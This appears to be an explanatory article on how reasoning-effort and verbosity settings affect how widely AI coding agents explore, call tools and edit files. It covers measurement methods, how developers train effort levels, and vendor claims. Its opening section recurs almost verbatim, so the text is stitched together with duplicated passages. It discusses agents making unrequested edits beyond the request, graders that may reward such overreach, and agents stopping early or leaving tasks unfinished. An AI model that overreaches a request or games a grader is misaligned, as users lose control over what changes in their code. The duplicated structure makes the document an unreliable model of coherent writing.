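# Reasoning effort settings and how widely AI agents explore and edit

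## What effort and verbosity settings are, and how an agent's breadth is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to read a file, run a command or open a web page. People use agents to fix bugs, write features, search the web and compile research. Many models used in agents have a reasoning effort setting, which adjusts how much work the model puts into a request. Some also have a verbosity setting, which adjusts the length of the visible answer. Effort levels usually run from none or low up to xhigh (extra high) or max.

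People who raise the effort setting mostly want better results, but the agent may also read more of the project, take more steps, or change more code than they asked for. A setting can change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns a request into a result. The model runs inside a harness, the software that provides its tools and runs its tool calls. The harness combines its instructions, the list of tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model often writes intermediate reasoning ("thinking"), then either produces a final message or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One request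 can lead to hundreds of calls, and the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine rather than the final message.

*How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests for auth.ts. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures. It then opens auth.ts and the matching test file together, edits auth.ts, reruns the tests, and writes a closing message once they pass. That makes five tool calls in three round trips, because a model can request several calls at once. Anthropic uses "turn" for one round trip, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final answer, so turn counts from the two products aren't comparable. It is safer to count from the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps on one task.

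### What the effort setting is, and what it is not

OpenAI and Anthropic define effort differently. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, effort controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds (tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write). Anthropic's *Effort* defines the setting more broadly, as affecting every token the model produces, including tool calls, so it works even with thinking off. Both settings work because the developers trained their models to respond to the name of the effort level.

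The list of levels depends on the model. GPT-5.4 takes none, low, medium, high and xhigh. OpenAI added max above these for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists low to max, without none. Claude Fable 5.2 also has five levels, from low to max. The same level can mean different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as those of Claude Sonnet 5. The default also varies. It is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer who upgraded without ever setting the level went from high to medium.

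Anthropic's *Steering thinking* distinguishes the effort setting, which is soft guidance, from the maximum-tokens parameter, which is a hard cap that the model never generates past. The cap applies to each request separately, so it does not limit the total for a job in which an agent loop makes many requests. Harnesses offer other caps for that, on round trips or on money. With a cap of two round trips, the agent in the auth.ts example would have stopped before it edited anything. At a low effort level, the agent instead takes a shorter route to its own final message, without being interrupted.

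A task budget is an advisory number of tokens for the entire loop, which the model sees as a running countdown. It falls somewhere between a cap and an effort level. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes effort as tuning depth and task budgets as tuning breadth, which would suggest that effort has little influence on breadth. But Hallie (2026), also writing for Anthropic, says in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort governs how many files the model reads and how many tools it uses. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and only measurements of agents at work can show which is more accurate.

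Switching thinking off is a separate control from effort. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that in Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the software does this by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the response, and the model continues straight to the answer. An effort setting doesn't guarantee that a model will think or that it won't. Claude still thinks about hard problems at low effort, and even at max effort it can skip thinking on a request that only processes a tool result.

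Choosing another model changes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model is capable of. Raschka's example is GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes named Luna, Terra and Sol, each with its own weights. Raising the effort keeps the same weights but lets the model use more tokens. A smaller model at high effort sometimes scores about as well as a larger one at low effort.

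The verbosity setting controls how long the model's visible answer should be, and in GPT-5.4 it can be low, medium or high. OpenAI says it leaves the model's reasoning mostly the same, though in programming tasks low verbosity gives shorter code with little commentary and higher values give longer code with inline explanations.

### Exploration, tool calls and edit footprint

Exploration means actions that gather information without changing anything. *TrajMark* (2026) sorts coding agents' actions into families, three of which are read-only: inspecting directories, searching for names or text, and reading all or part of a file. A web agent explores by running searches and opening pages.

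The number of tool calls covers all of that and everything else the agent does through the harness, such as running tests, building packages and editing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyses 143,209 trajectories and counts every attempted call except the final submission, including malformed calls that the harness rejected.

The edit footprint is the set of files and lines the agent changed, compared with what the request needed. An unrequested edit is a change that the user didn't ask for and the request didn't need. An agent overreaches when it makes unrequested edits and underreaches when it leaves part of the request undone.

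An example shows how these can differ. Suppose a web shop applies a discount twice, and fixing the bug requires changing three lines in one file. The same agent attempts the fix three times.

| | Files read | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Run B | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Run C | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Run B explored almost three times as widely as Run A and delivered the same fix. The user paid for some extra tokens and waited longer, but has no extra code to review. The wider exploration may have been useful if the agent read the seven additional files to check that nothing else relied on the faulty price. Run C read about as much as Run A but changed twenty times as many lines, and it is the only run where overreach is a concern.

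Even Run C's edits may all have been necessary. Three other files may each have contained a correction that added the missing money back, so that the shop's final prices came out right. Fixing only the discount would then make those prices too high. In that case, the request needed more than three changed lines, and Run C completed it while Runs A and B did not. The number of changed lines can't settle this, so someone has to work out what the request needed.

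The number of tool calls can also vary independently of the number of files opened. Run B could use five calls: three to open its eleven files, one to make the edit and one to run the tests. Run A could need a dozen calls if it opened four files one at a time and reran the tests after each changed line.

### Reads are not files, and edits are not lines

The number of reads an agent makes can differ from the number of distinct files it sees. An agent that pages through a 900-line file in three portions, then looks at it again after editing, makes four reads of one file. Conversely, one shell command can print several files, and one search can show matching lines from twenty files without opening any of them. Badertdinov and Golubev's software, a rule-based parser that sorts each call into a category, therefore records whether a read opened a file directly or continued an earlier view of it.

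The number of actions an agent takes can be a poor measure of how much code it sees. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved the same task, in a library called ytmusicapi, in all five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. But one of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands requested the first 800 lines of a file, while Claude Opus 5 made many narrow queries with trimmed output. The averages therefore don't show that Claude Opus 5 saw five times as much code.

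Anthropic says that lower effort levels tend to combine several operations into fewer calls. If so, the number of calls can fall while the agent reads the same amount of code. The share of activity spent on exploration can also mislead, because it stays the same when an agent doubles both its reading and everything else it does.

Edits are harder to count than reads. A parser has to recognise changes made with a dedicated editing tool, with shell commands, or with a short Python script that rewrites the file. Badertdinov and Golubev checked their parser on 500 actions against labels on which at least five of six leading language models agreed. It matched the labels 96.6 percent of the time on how a file was read, 82.4 percent on the main type of action, 77.0 percent on whether the target was a test file or some other file, and 68.8 percent on the kind of edit. I would therefore give edit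 counts less weight than read counts from the same trajectories.

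## What effort and verbosity settings are, and how an agent's breadth is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools to read files, run commands or open web pages. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and write features, and others use them to search the web or compile research. Many of the models behind these agents have a reasoning effort setting, which sets how much work the model should put into a request, and some also have a verbosity setting for the length of the visible answer. Effort levels usually run from none or low up to xhigh (extra high) or max.

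People who raise the effort setting mostly want better results, but the agent may also read more of the project, take more steps, or change more code than they asked it to. A setting can change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness, the software that offers the model its tools and runs the tool calls, builds a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model often writes out intermediate reasoning ("thinking"), then either produces a final message or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds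 of calls, and the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine, not the closing message.

*How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests for the file auth.ts. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures. It then opens auth.ts and the matching test file together, edits auth.ts, reruns the tests, and writes a closing message once they pass. That makes five tool calls in three round trips, because a model can request several calls at once. Anthropic uses "turn" for one round trip, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final answer, so turn counts from the two products aren't comparable. It is safer to count from the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps on one task.

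### What the effort setting is, and what it is not

The two companies define the setting differently. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, effort controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds (tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write). Anthropic's *Effort* defines it more broadly, as a setting that affects every token the model produces, including tool calls, so it works even with thinking off. Both settings work because the developers trained their models to respond to the level's name.

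The available effort levels depend on the model. GPT-5.4 takes none, low, medium, high and xhigh. OpenAI also lists max for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists low to max, without none. The same level can also mean different amounts of work in different models. Anthropic warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as those of Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who upgraded without ever setting a level went from high to medium.

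Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance and the maximum-tokens parameter as a hard cap that the model never generates past. The cap applies to each request separately, so it does not limit a whole agent job, which involves many requests. Harnesses offer other caps for the whole job, on round trips or on money. With a cap of two round trips, the agent in the auth.ts example would have stopped before it edited anything. A low effort level does not interrupt the agent, but leads it to take a shorter route to its own final message.

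A task budget is somewhere between a cap and an effort level. It is an advisory number of tokens for the entire loop, which the model receives as a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes effort as tuning depth and task budgets as tuning breadth, which would suggest that effort leaves breadth more or less unchanged. But Hallie (2026), also writing for Anthropic in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, says that effort governs how many files the model reads and how many tools it uses. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and only measurements of agents at work can show which is more accurate.

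Switching thinking off is a separate control from effort. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that in Qwen3, an open-weight model, the software does this by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so the model goes straight to the answer. An effort setting doesn't guarantee whether the model will think. According to Anthropic, Claude can skip thinking even at max effort on a request that only processes a tool result, and it still thinks about sufficiently hard problems at low effort.

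Finally, choosing another model changes the weights, the numbers learned in training that set the range of what the model can do. Raschka's example is GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol, each with its own weights. Raising the effort keeps the same weights and lets the model use more tokens. A smaller model at higher effort sometimes scores about as well as a larger one at lower effort.

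The verbosity setting sets how long the model's visible answer should be, and in GPT-5.4 it can be low, medium or high. OpenAI says it leaves the model's reasoning mostly the same, though in programming tasks low verbosity gives shorter code with little commentary and the higher values give longer code with explanations inside it.

### Exploration, tool calls and edit footprint

Exploration means gathering information without changing anything. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on proving who owns an agent's trajectories, sorts coding agents' actions into families. Three of these are read-only: inspecting directories, searching for names or text, and reading all or part of a file. Web agents explore by running searches and opening pages.

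The number of tool calls covers all of that and everything else the agent does through the harness, such as running tests, building packages and editing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyses 143,209 trajectories and counts every attempted call, including malformed ones, except the final submission.

An agent's edit footprint is the set of files and lines it changed, compared with what it needed to change to fulfill the request. An unrequested edit is a change that the user didn't ask for and that wasn't needed to fulfill the request. An agent overreaches when it makes unrequested edits and underreaches when it leaves part of the request undone.

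An example shows how these can differ. Suppose a web shop applies a discount twice, and fixing the bug requires changing three lines in one file. The same agent attempts the fix three times.

| | Files read | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Run B | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Run C | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Run B explored almost three times as widely as Run A and made the same fix. The user paid for some extra tokens and waited longer, but has no extra code to review. The wider exploration may have helped if the agent used the seven additional files to check that nothing else relied on the faulty price. Run C read about as much as Run A but changed twenty times as many lines, and it is the only run in which the agent may have overreached.

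Even Run C may have changed only what it needed to. Three other files may each have contained a correction that added the missing money back, so that the shop's final prices came out right. Fixing only the discount would then make those prices too high. In that case, the request needed more than three changed lines, and Run C completed it while Runs A and B did not. Someone has to work out what the request needed, because the number of changed lines doesn't show it.

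A run that opens more files can also make fewer tool calls. Run B could open its eleven files with three commands, make the edit and run the tests, all in five calls. Run A could need a dozen calls because it opens four files one at a time and reruns the tests after each changed line.

### Reads are not files, and edits are not lines

The number of reads an agent makes can differ from the number of distinct files it reads. An agent that pages through a 900-line file in three portions makes three reads of one file, and a fourth if it looks again after editing. Conversely, one shell command can print several files, and one search can show matching lines from twenty files without opening any of them in full. Badertdinov and Golubev's rule-based parser, which sorts each call, therefore records whether a read opened a file directly or continued an earlier view of it.

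In one of their cases, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved the same task in the ytmusicapi code library in all five of their runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. These averages don't show that Claude Opus 5 saw five times as much code, because it ran many narrow queries with trimmed output, while one of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands requested the first 800 lines of a file.

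This matters especially for effort, because Anthropic says that at lower levels the model tends to combine several operations into fewer calls. If so, the number of calls can fall while the amount of code the agent reads stays the same. Exploration share can also mislead, because it doesn't change when an agent doubles both its reading and everything else it does.

Edits are harder to count than reads. Agents change files with a dedicated editing tool, with shell commands, or with a short Python script that rewrites the file, and a parser has to recognise all of these. Badertdinov and Golubev checked their parser on a sample of 500 actions, against labels on which at least five of six leading language models agreed. It matched the labels 96.6 percent of the time on how the agent read a file, 82.4 percent on the main type of action, 77.0 percent on whether the target was a test file, and 68.8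 percent on the kind of edit. Even an accurate count of edits doesn't measure how much code changed, because one script can rewrite sixty lines and ten small edits can rework the same three. Measuring the edit footprint requires comparing the code before and after the run.

### Effort sweeps and run-to-run variation

An effort sweep is the cleanest way to find out what the setting does. Researchers run the same model on the same tasks at several effort levels and keep everything else the same, including the harness, the instructions, the tools, the starting state of the code and any caps. The harness alone can change the record a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4 percent of its recognised edits with the native editing tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 37.0 percent in a generic one. For their sweep, Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks,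 twice at each of four effort levels, for a total of 880 trajectories.

Some conditions are hard to hold constant when comparing effort levels. A token cap that leaves plenty of room at low effort may cut runs short at max, so the same cap does not quite create the same conditions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a provider can change what runs under a hosted model's name at any time, so it helps to run the levels at the same time instead of a week apart.

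A bigger problem is that the same agent does something different each time it runs the same task at the same setting. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy score) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. A difference between high and low effort could therefore easily be luck if each level is run only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of how this misleads. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, but a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and there were no repeated runs to show whether that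 would happen again.

To check how often behaviour, rather than scores, appears to differ by chance, Badertdinov and Golubev randomly split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves and compared them as if they came from different agents. On any one measure, such as the number of actions or the share of exploration, the usual statistical test found a difference about 6 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent that the test allows for. Across the six measures they tracked, however, at least one differed in 30.5 percent of the splits, and three or more differed in only 0.8 percent. A sweep that reports a shift in one measure out of six is therefore weak evidence of a real change, unless the researchers named that measure in advance or the shift is large.

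## How models are trained to respond to an effort setting

An effort level reaches the model as a few words or a number in its prompt. Developers teach the model to respond to it in post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents. They mainly use two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, so a developer can pair the label "low" with short examples and "high" with long ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If long attempts lose more points under "low" than under "high", the model learns to work more briefly at low effort.

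### What developers have disclosed

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models from OpenAI. A developer selects one of three reasoning levels by putting a keyword such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI says little about the training beyond that it trained the models to support the three levels and that higher levels make their reasoning longer on average. It also trained them to search the web, open pages and run Python code, but doesn't mention any link between this training and the effort levels. It is therefore unclear whether training at low effort discouraged tool calls or only long reasoning.

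Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches a chosen number of tokens, the software interrupts it with an instruction to stop thinking, and the model writes its final answer from what it has worked out so far. Raschka notes that Alibaba didn't explicitly train Qwen3 to answer from unfinished reasoning. The ability emerged after a fine-tuning stage that mixed examples with and without reasoning. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to do this by cutting off the reasoning in training examples at random points and keeping the original final answers. Such a budget limits only the reasoning, so it doesn't discourage an agent from opening files, though it leaves the agent less room to plan which ones to open.

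DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, then merged them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. In reinforcement learning, each mode had its own length penalty and its own context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. According to Raschka, Think Max has a longer window and a smaller penalty, but DeepSeek hasn't published the exact penalties. DeepSeek merged the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and training shifts its choice of each token towards what a specialist would have chosen.

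In Think Max mode, the system prompt also starts with an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to test its logic against edge cases and write out every hypothesis it rejects. Raschka points out that this text wouldn't have the same effect on another model, because it selects behaviour that DeepSeek had already trained into its own. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with effort, on agentic as well as reasoning benchmarks. The longer output could come from extra tool calls or from longer reasoning between the same calls.

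Moonshot trains Kimi K3 with a token budget for each problem. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning at several effort levels across general, agentic and coding tasks, and Raschka gives details from the full report. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response within budget gets +1, a wrong one within budget gets 0, and any response over budget gets −1. Agentic tasks have a different reward. Moonshot first trains a max-effort specialist on a generous budget, then lowers the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It does this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distils the resulting nine specialists into one model.

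Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, add that in agentic tasks the same budget covers both reasoning and tool-call arguments. The arguments are what the model writes to make a call, such as a search term, a file path or the new code in an edit.

Budgets can also make a model too brief. With the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot found that a model trained under a fixed budget can learn short solutions so thoroughly that it no longer benefits from extra tokens. Moonshot therefore alternated between training phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only once the model solved it often enough. In a test on a related model, K2 Thinking, this method cut token use by 25 to 30 percent with little change in benchmark scores.

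Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses an effort value between 0 and 1 instead of named levels. During reinforcement learning, the system message stated the effort value, and the company penalized each generated token more heavily at lower effort. Reinforcement learning made up most of Inkling's post-training and included more than 30 million attempts. The company hasn't published its formula or the penalties. On its *thinking effort* page for developers, it lists a default value of 0.9 and advises those who fine-tune the model further to generate their examples at one effort value and keep that value in the prompt during training.

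Models can also learn effort settings by imitation, without a penalty for using tokens. The open model in *K2-V2* (2025) learned low, medium and high effort through fine-tuning on examples that gpt-oss-120b helped to generate. Its responses are fairly consistent in length at low and medium effort but vary widely at high effort, which may mean that it adapts to the difficulty of the problem. Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium-effort mode also started as an imitation of gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. NVIDIA then refined it with length-adjusted rewards on about 2.5 percent of the reinforcement learning prompts.

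Anthropic discloses much less about Claude. Hallie explains that the level sets how thorough and certain Claude needs to be before it treats a task as done. Anthropic also watches for "overthinking" during training, because it makes the model less effective. The company hasn't disclosed the rewards, the training examples, or whether training penalizes length or tool calls. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the levels of GPT-5.6 either. Raschka suspects that it combined fine-tuning examples with length-dependent rewards, and that choosing a level only changes the system prompt. It is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one, that penalties on token use shaped the effort levels of Claude and GPT-5.6.

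### A simplified reward

A simple formula captures the main idea behind the length penalties:

reward = S − λ × T

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. T is the number of tokens the agent uses, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token, which is larger at lower effort settings.

Suppose the agent could take one more action, such as reading another file. Without it, the agent succeeds with probability p and uses T tokens, so its expected reward is p − λT. The action uses c more tokens and raises the probability of success by d, which changes the expected reward by d − λc. The action therefore increases the expected reward only if d is greater than λc.

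Take a read that costs 2,000 tokens and adds 0.02 to the chance of success:

| | Low effort (λ = 0.00002) | High effort (λ = 0.000002) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in chance of success | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Token cost of the read | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Change in expected reward | −0.02 | +0.016 |
| What the agent does | Skips the read | Makes the read |

Training reinforces the attempts that scored well. Over many attempts, the agent comes to behave roughly as if it followed the rule, without doing this calculation at every step.

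Later reads usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose six reads use 2,000 tokens each and add 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.003 to the chance of success. The low-effort agent stops after the third and the high-effort agent after the fifth. The rule thus predicts wider exploration at higher effort, with diminishing benefit. It also predicts underreach at low effort. Suppose finishing an awkward part of the request takes 3,000 tokens and adds 0.05 to the chance of success. The penalty for those tokens is 0.06 at low effort, so the agent leaves that part undone, but only 0.006 at high effort, so the agent finishes it.

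These predictions depend on which tokens the developer counts. The model writes the command that opens a file, but the harness supplies the file's contents. If only the model's own tokens count, and the command takes 50 of them, the penalty for reading the file is just 0.001 even at low effort. The agent then reads the file at both effort levels, unless it would also need a lot of reasoning to use what it read. But the model has to write the new code in an edit itself, so this kind of token penalty could restrain large edits more than reading.

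A steady per-token penalty applies to every token, whereas a budget like Kimi K3's adds no penalty for extra tokens while the agent is well within it, but a large one if the agent goes over. Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of success and one more read would raise it to 0.62. Under the rewards for simple tasks, the read increases the expected reward only if its risk of breaking the budget is less than about 1.2 percent. An agent trained this way might explore freely at first and then stop abruptly.

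The rule also applies to each action separately, although a little reasoning can save many tool calls. Sun and colleagues found that agents with reasoning switched off sometimes took longer routes than the same agents at low effort, so the rule does not reliably predict the fewest actions at "none".

### Why equally named levels don't match

Each developer chooses its own penalties, budgets or examples, so settings with the same name can produce different behavior. One company might train "high" with a per-token penalty of λ = 0.000002 and another with λ = 0.000015. The penalty for the 2,000-token read would then be 0.004 at the first company and 0.03 at the second. If the read adds 0.02 to the expected reward, only the first company's agent would make it.

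Even if both companies used the same λ, their agents could behave differently. A model that finds the bug in the first file gains less from opening a second, so it stops sooner. The training tasks also determine which actions the model learns are worth taking.

The rank of a level called "high" also varies between models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, offers none, high and max, so "high" is its lowest level with reasoning. Kimi K3 offers low, high and max, which puts "high" in the middle. In Inkling, high effort is 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

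Sun and colleagues add that length-dependent rewards don't guarantee that a higher effort level does better on every task, even within one model. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved. They ran each task once per level, so chance may explain the drop.

### Two predictions about unrequested edits

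If the grader checks only whether the agent fulfilled the request, an unrequested edit uses tokens without raising the chance of success, so it fails the rule at every effort level. Higher effort lowers the penalty for using tokens, but an edit with no benefit still isn't worth making. Under the rule, agents trained with accurate graders should therefore read more at high effort without making more unrequested edits.

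The prediction changes if graders sometimes reward the extra work. Suppose that tidying a neighbouring function uses 1,500 tokens, which reduces the reward by 0.03 at low effort and 0.003 at high effort. If the tidying raises the chance of a pass by 0.01, the agent does it only at high effort.

Graders could reward such edits by mistake. A language model used as a grader may give credit for thoroughness nobody asked for. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4 was trained with a grader of this type, which followed a written rubric. The model in training was also the grader, so a bias towards tidier code could affect both its edits and their scores. Automatic tests can have a similar effect if they check behaviour that the request didn't mention. An agent that can't predict what the tests cover may do better by making a doubtful edit, even if the edit is usually unnecessary.

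Agents could also make unrequested edits without being rewarded for them in training. If a developer sets the token penalty to zero at the highest effort level, training does not penalize useless edits, so it would not discourage a habit of making them that the model picked up earlier. A model that learns its effort levels by imitation may copy unrequested edits from its high-effort examples. Instructions can also contribute. The Think Max text instructs the model to resolve the root cause of a problem, which might lead an agent to fix more than the user mentioned.

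More reasoning might instead keep edits narrower, by helping a model notice the limits of a request. An agent that thinks for longer may realise that the user told it to leave the tests alone, or that a suspicious-looking file is unrelated to the bug. With less thought, it might rewrite a whole function because it hasn't worked out which line is wrong.

This fits the same rule if graders penalise overreach. Suppose that checking a planned change against the request takes 1,000 tokens and raises the chance of success by 0.01 by catching edits that the grader would reject. The penalty for those tokens is 0.02 at low effort and 0.002 at high effort, so the agent makes the check only at high effort.

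Both predictions still need testing. Developers have disclosed little about how their graders treat unrequested edits, and ordinary tests catch these edits only when they break something. Running the same tasks at different effort settings could show whether such edits become more or less common as effort rises.

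## What AI companies say the settings change

In their developer guides, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that their agents explore more and call more tools at higher effort. They make fewer claims about unrequested edits. Anthropic links such edits to effort for some of its models, while OpenAI's recent guides leave the scope of a change to the developer's written instructions.

### Exploration and tool calls

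By default, GPT-5 gathered context very thoroughly. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for the model recommended a lower effort setting to developers who wanted fewer tangential tool calls. According to the guide, lower effort reduces the depth of exploration and makes the agent faster, and many workflows give consistent results at medium or even low effort. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with AI* similarly says the setting controls how much GPT-5 thinks "and how readily it calls tools". Besides the effort setting, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* recommends giving the agent a tool budget and telling it when to be more or less thorough.

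OpenAI now defines effort as guidance on how much to think during a task, and matches each level to suitable kinds of work. Low suits tasks that involve tool use, planning and search, while xhigh suits deep research and long agent runs. These pairings help a developer choose a level, but they don't establish that xhigh adds tool calls, because deep research takes many calls at any level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* comes closer to a claim about breadth by offering max effort for demanding tasks that need more exploration and verification, which implies that the model explores and verifies more at max. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page that covers OpenAI's models, lists two possible results of lowering the setting, faster responses and fewer reasoning tokens.

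Anthropic says lower effort means "fewer and terser tool calls", while at higher effort Claude might make more calls, explain its plan before acting, summarise its changes in detail and write more comprehensive code comments. Unlike the plan and the summary, the comments add to the edit footprint because they end up in the user's files. Anthropic's tutorial *What does Claude's effort setting control* adds that at higher effort Claude might try an approach, check the output and redo what didn't work before the user sees a reply. An agent that works this way could make many edits and still leave a small change at the end.

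How much a developer notices the effect may depend on the model's default behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 tends to reason where it could call a tool. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* recommends higher effort to counter this, and reports substantially more tool use in agentic search and coding at high and xhigh effort. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, explores more before starting work than earlier models did, especially at higher effort, and may follow several lines of research unprompted. To limit this, Anthropic recommends first softening any instructions that push the model to be thorough, then lowering the effort if that fails.

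Anthropic says that Opus 4.6's early research often improves the final result. However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that at higher effort the model can gather more context than routine work needs. Anthropic also says that when Claude Haiku 5.5 works from a long agent prompt at low effort, it is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Claude Fable 5.1 also searches less often at low effort, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

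These claims all point in the same direction, across two companies and several generations of models, but they give much less information about the size of the effect. "Substantially more" tool use could mean a fifth more calls or three times as many, and the companies rarely separate the number of calls from the number of distinct files. Of these sources, only Hallie's article on Claude Code mentions files specifically.

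Subagents can also make exploration harder to measure. A subagent is a separate run of a model that takes on part of the main agent's job. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 may start subagents to explore code when a single search command would be enough, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that model also delegates readily. Neither mentions effort. But if a harness records each subagent's work separately, the main agent's trajectory could show only one call even though a subagent opened thirty files.

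### How far the agent goes before it stops

In July 2026, Hallie told Claude Code users that effort also affects how much Claude verifies and how far it continues through a multi-step task before checking in. She said that at lower effort, Claude tends to ask the user for more context rather than use tokens to work something out.

This can make work for the user that a count of tool calls doesn't include. Suppose the agent fixing the web shop's double discount doesn't know which part of the code produces the final price. At high effort it might open eight files and find out. At low effort it might open two and ask the user, who then has to remember the answer or do some of the exploring. The question can also use up some of the tokens that the agent saved. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 tends to use more tokens in interactive sessions, mainly because it reasons more after each message from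 the user.

In an automated test with nobody to answer, an agent that stops to ask a question leaves the task unfinished. A low-effort agent might therefore do too little in a test but finish the same job in everyday use after a one-line reply from the user.

According to Hallie, Claude often starts with a plan whose depth and breadth depend partly on the effort level, but even at higher effort it revises the plan as results come in. In her example, Claude plans to check three hypotheses about a bug. If the first check finds the bug, Claude may drop the other two and tell the user why. She adds that higher effort generally won't inflate the work on simple tasks, though it makes Claude more likely to double-check. If she is right, effort sweeps should show smaller differences on easy tasks than on hard ones, and a benchmark of mostly easy tasks could miss the effect.

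Several of the companies' claims are about agents doing too little. Hallie advises users to raise the effort if Claude got something wrong because it skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a refactor partway through. For Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic recommends an explicit checklist when a task has several sections, presumably because the model might otherwise miss some. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that an older model, GPT-5, sometimes ended its runs prematurely at minimal effort.

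OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 says that Astra, the largest GPT-6.2 model, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends asking the model to verify that it has completed the work, and adds that higher effort can help it persist through the final checks on complex or long tasks. These checks add tool calls, such as test runs, but they lead to edits only when they reveal a fault. If higher effort mainly helps GPT-6.2 complete its final checks, an agent at high effort would make more tool calls but not necessarily more edits.

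Effort isn't the only reason agents stop early. Anthropic says that deep into a long session, Fable 5 occasionally announces its next command and then ends its turn without running it, but doesn't link this to the effort level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to stop for clarification, again without mentioning effort. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher effort level will fix an unfinished task.

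### Keeping to the request

Anthropic's clearest claim about scope is that Claude Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked for at lower effort levels. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. It makes the same claim about Opus 4.8 at low and medium.

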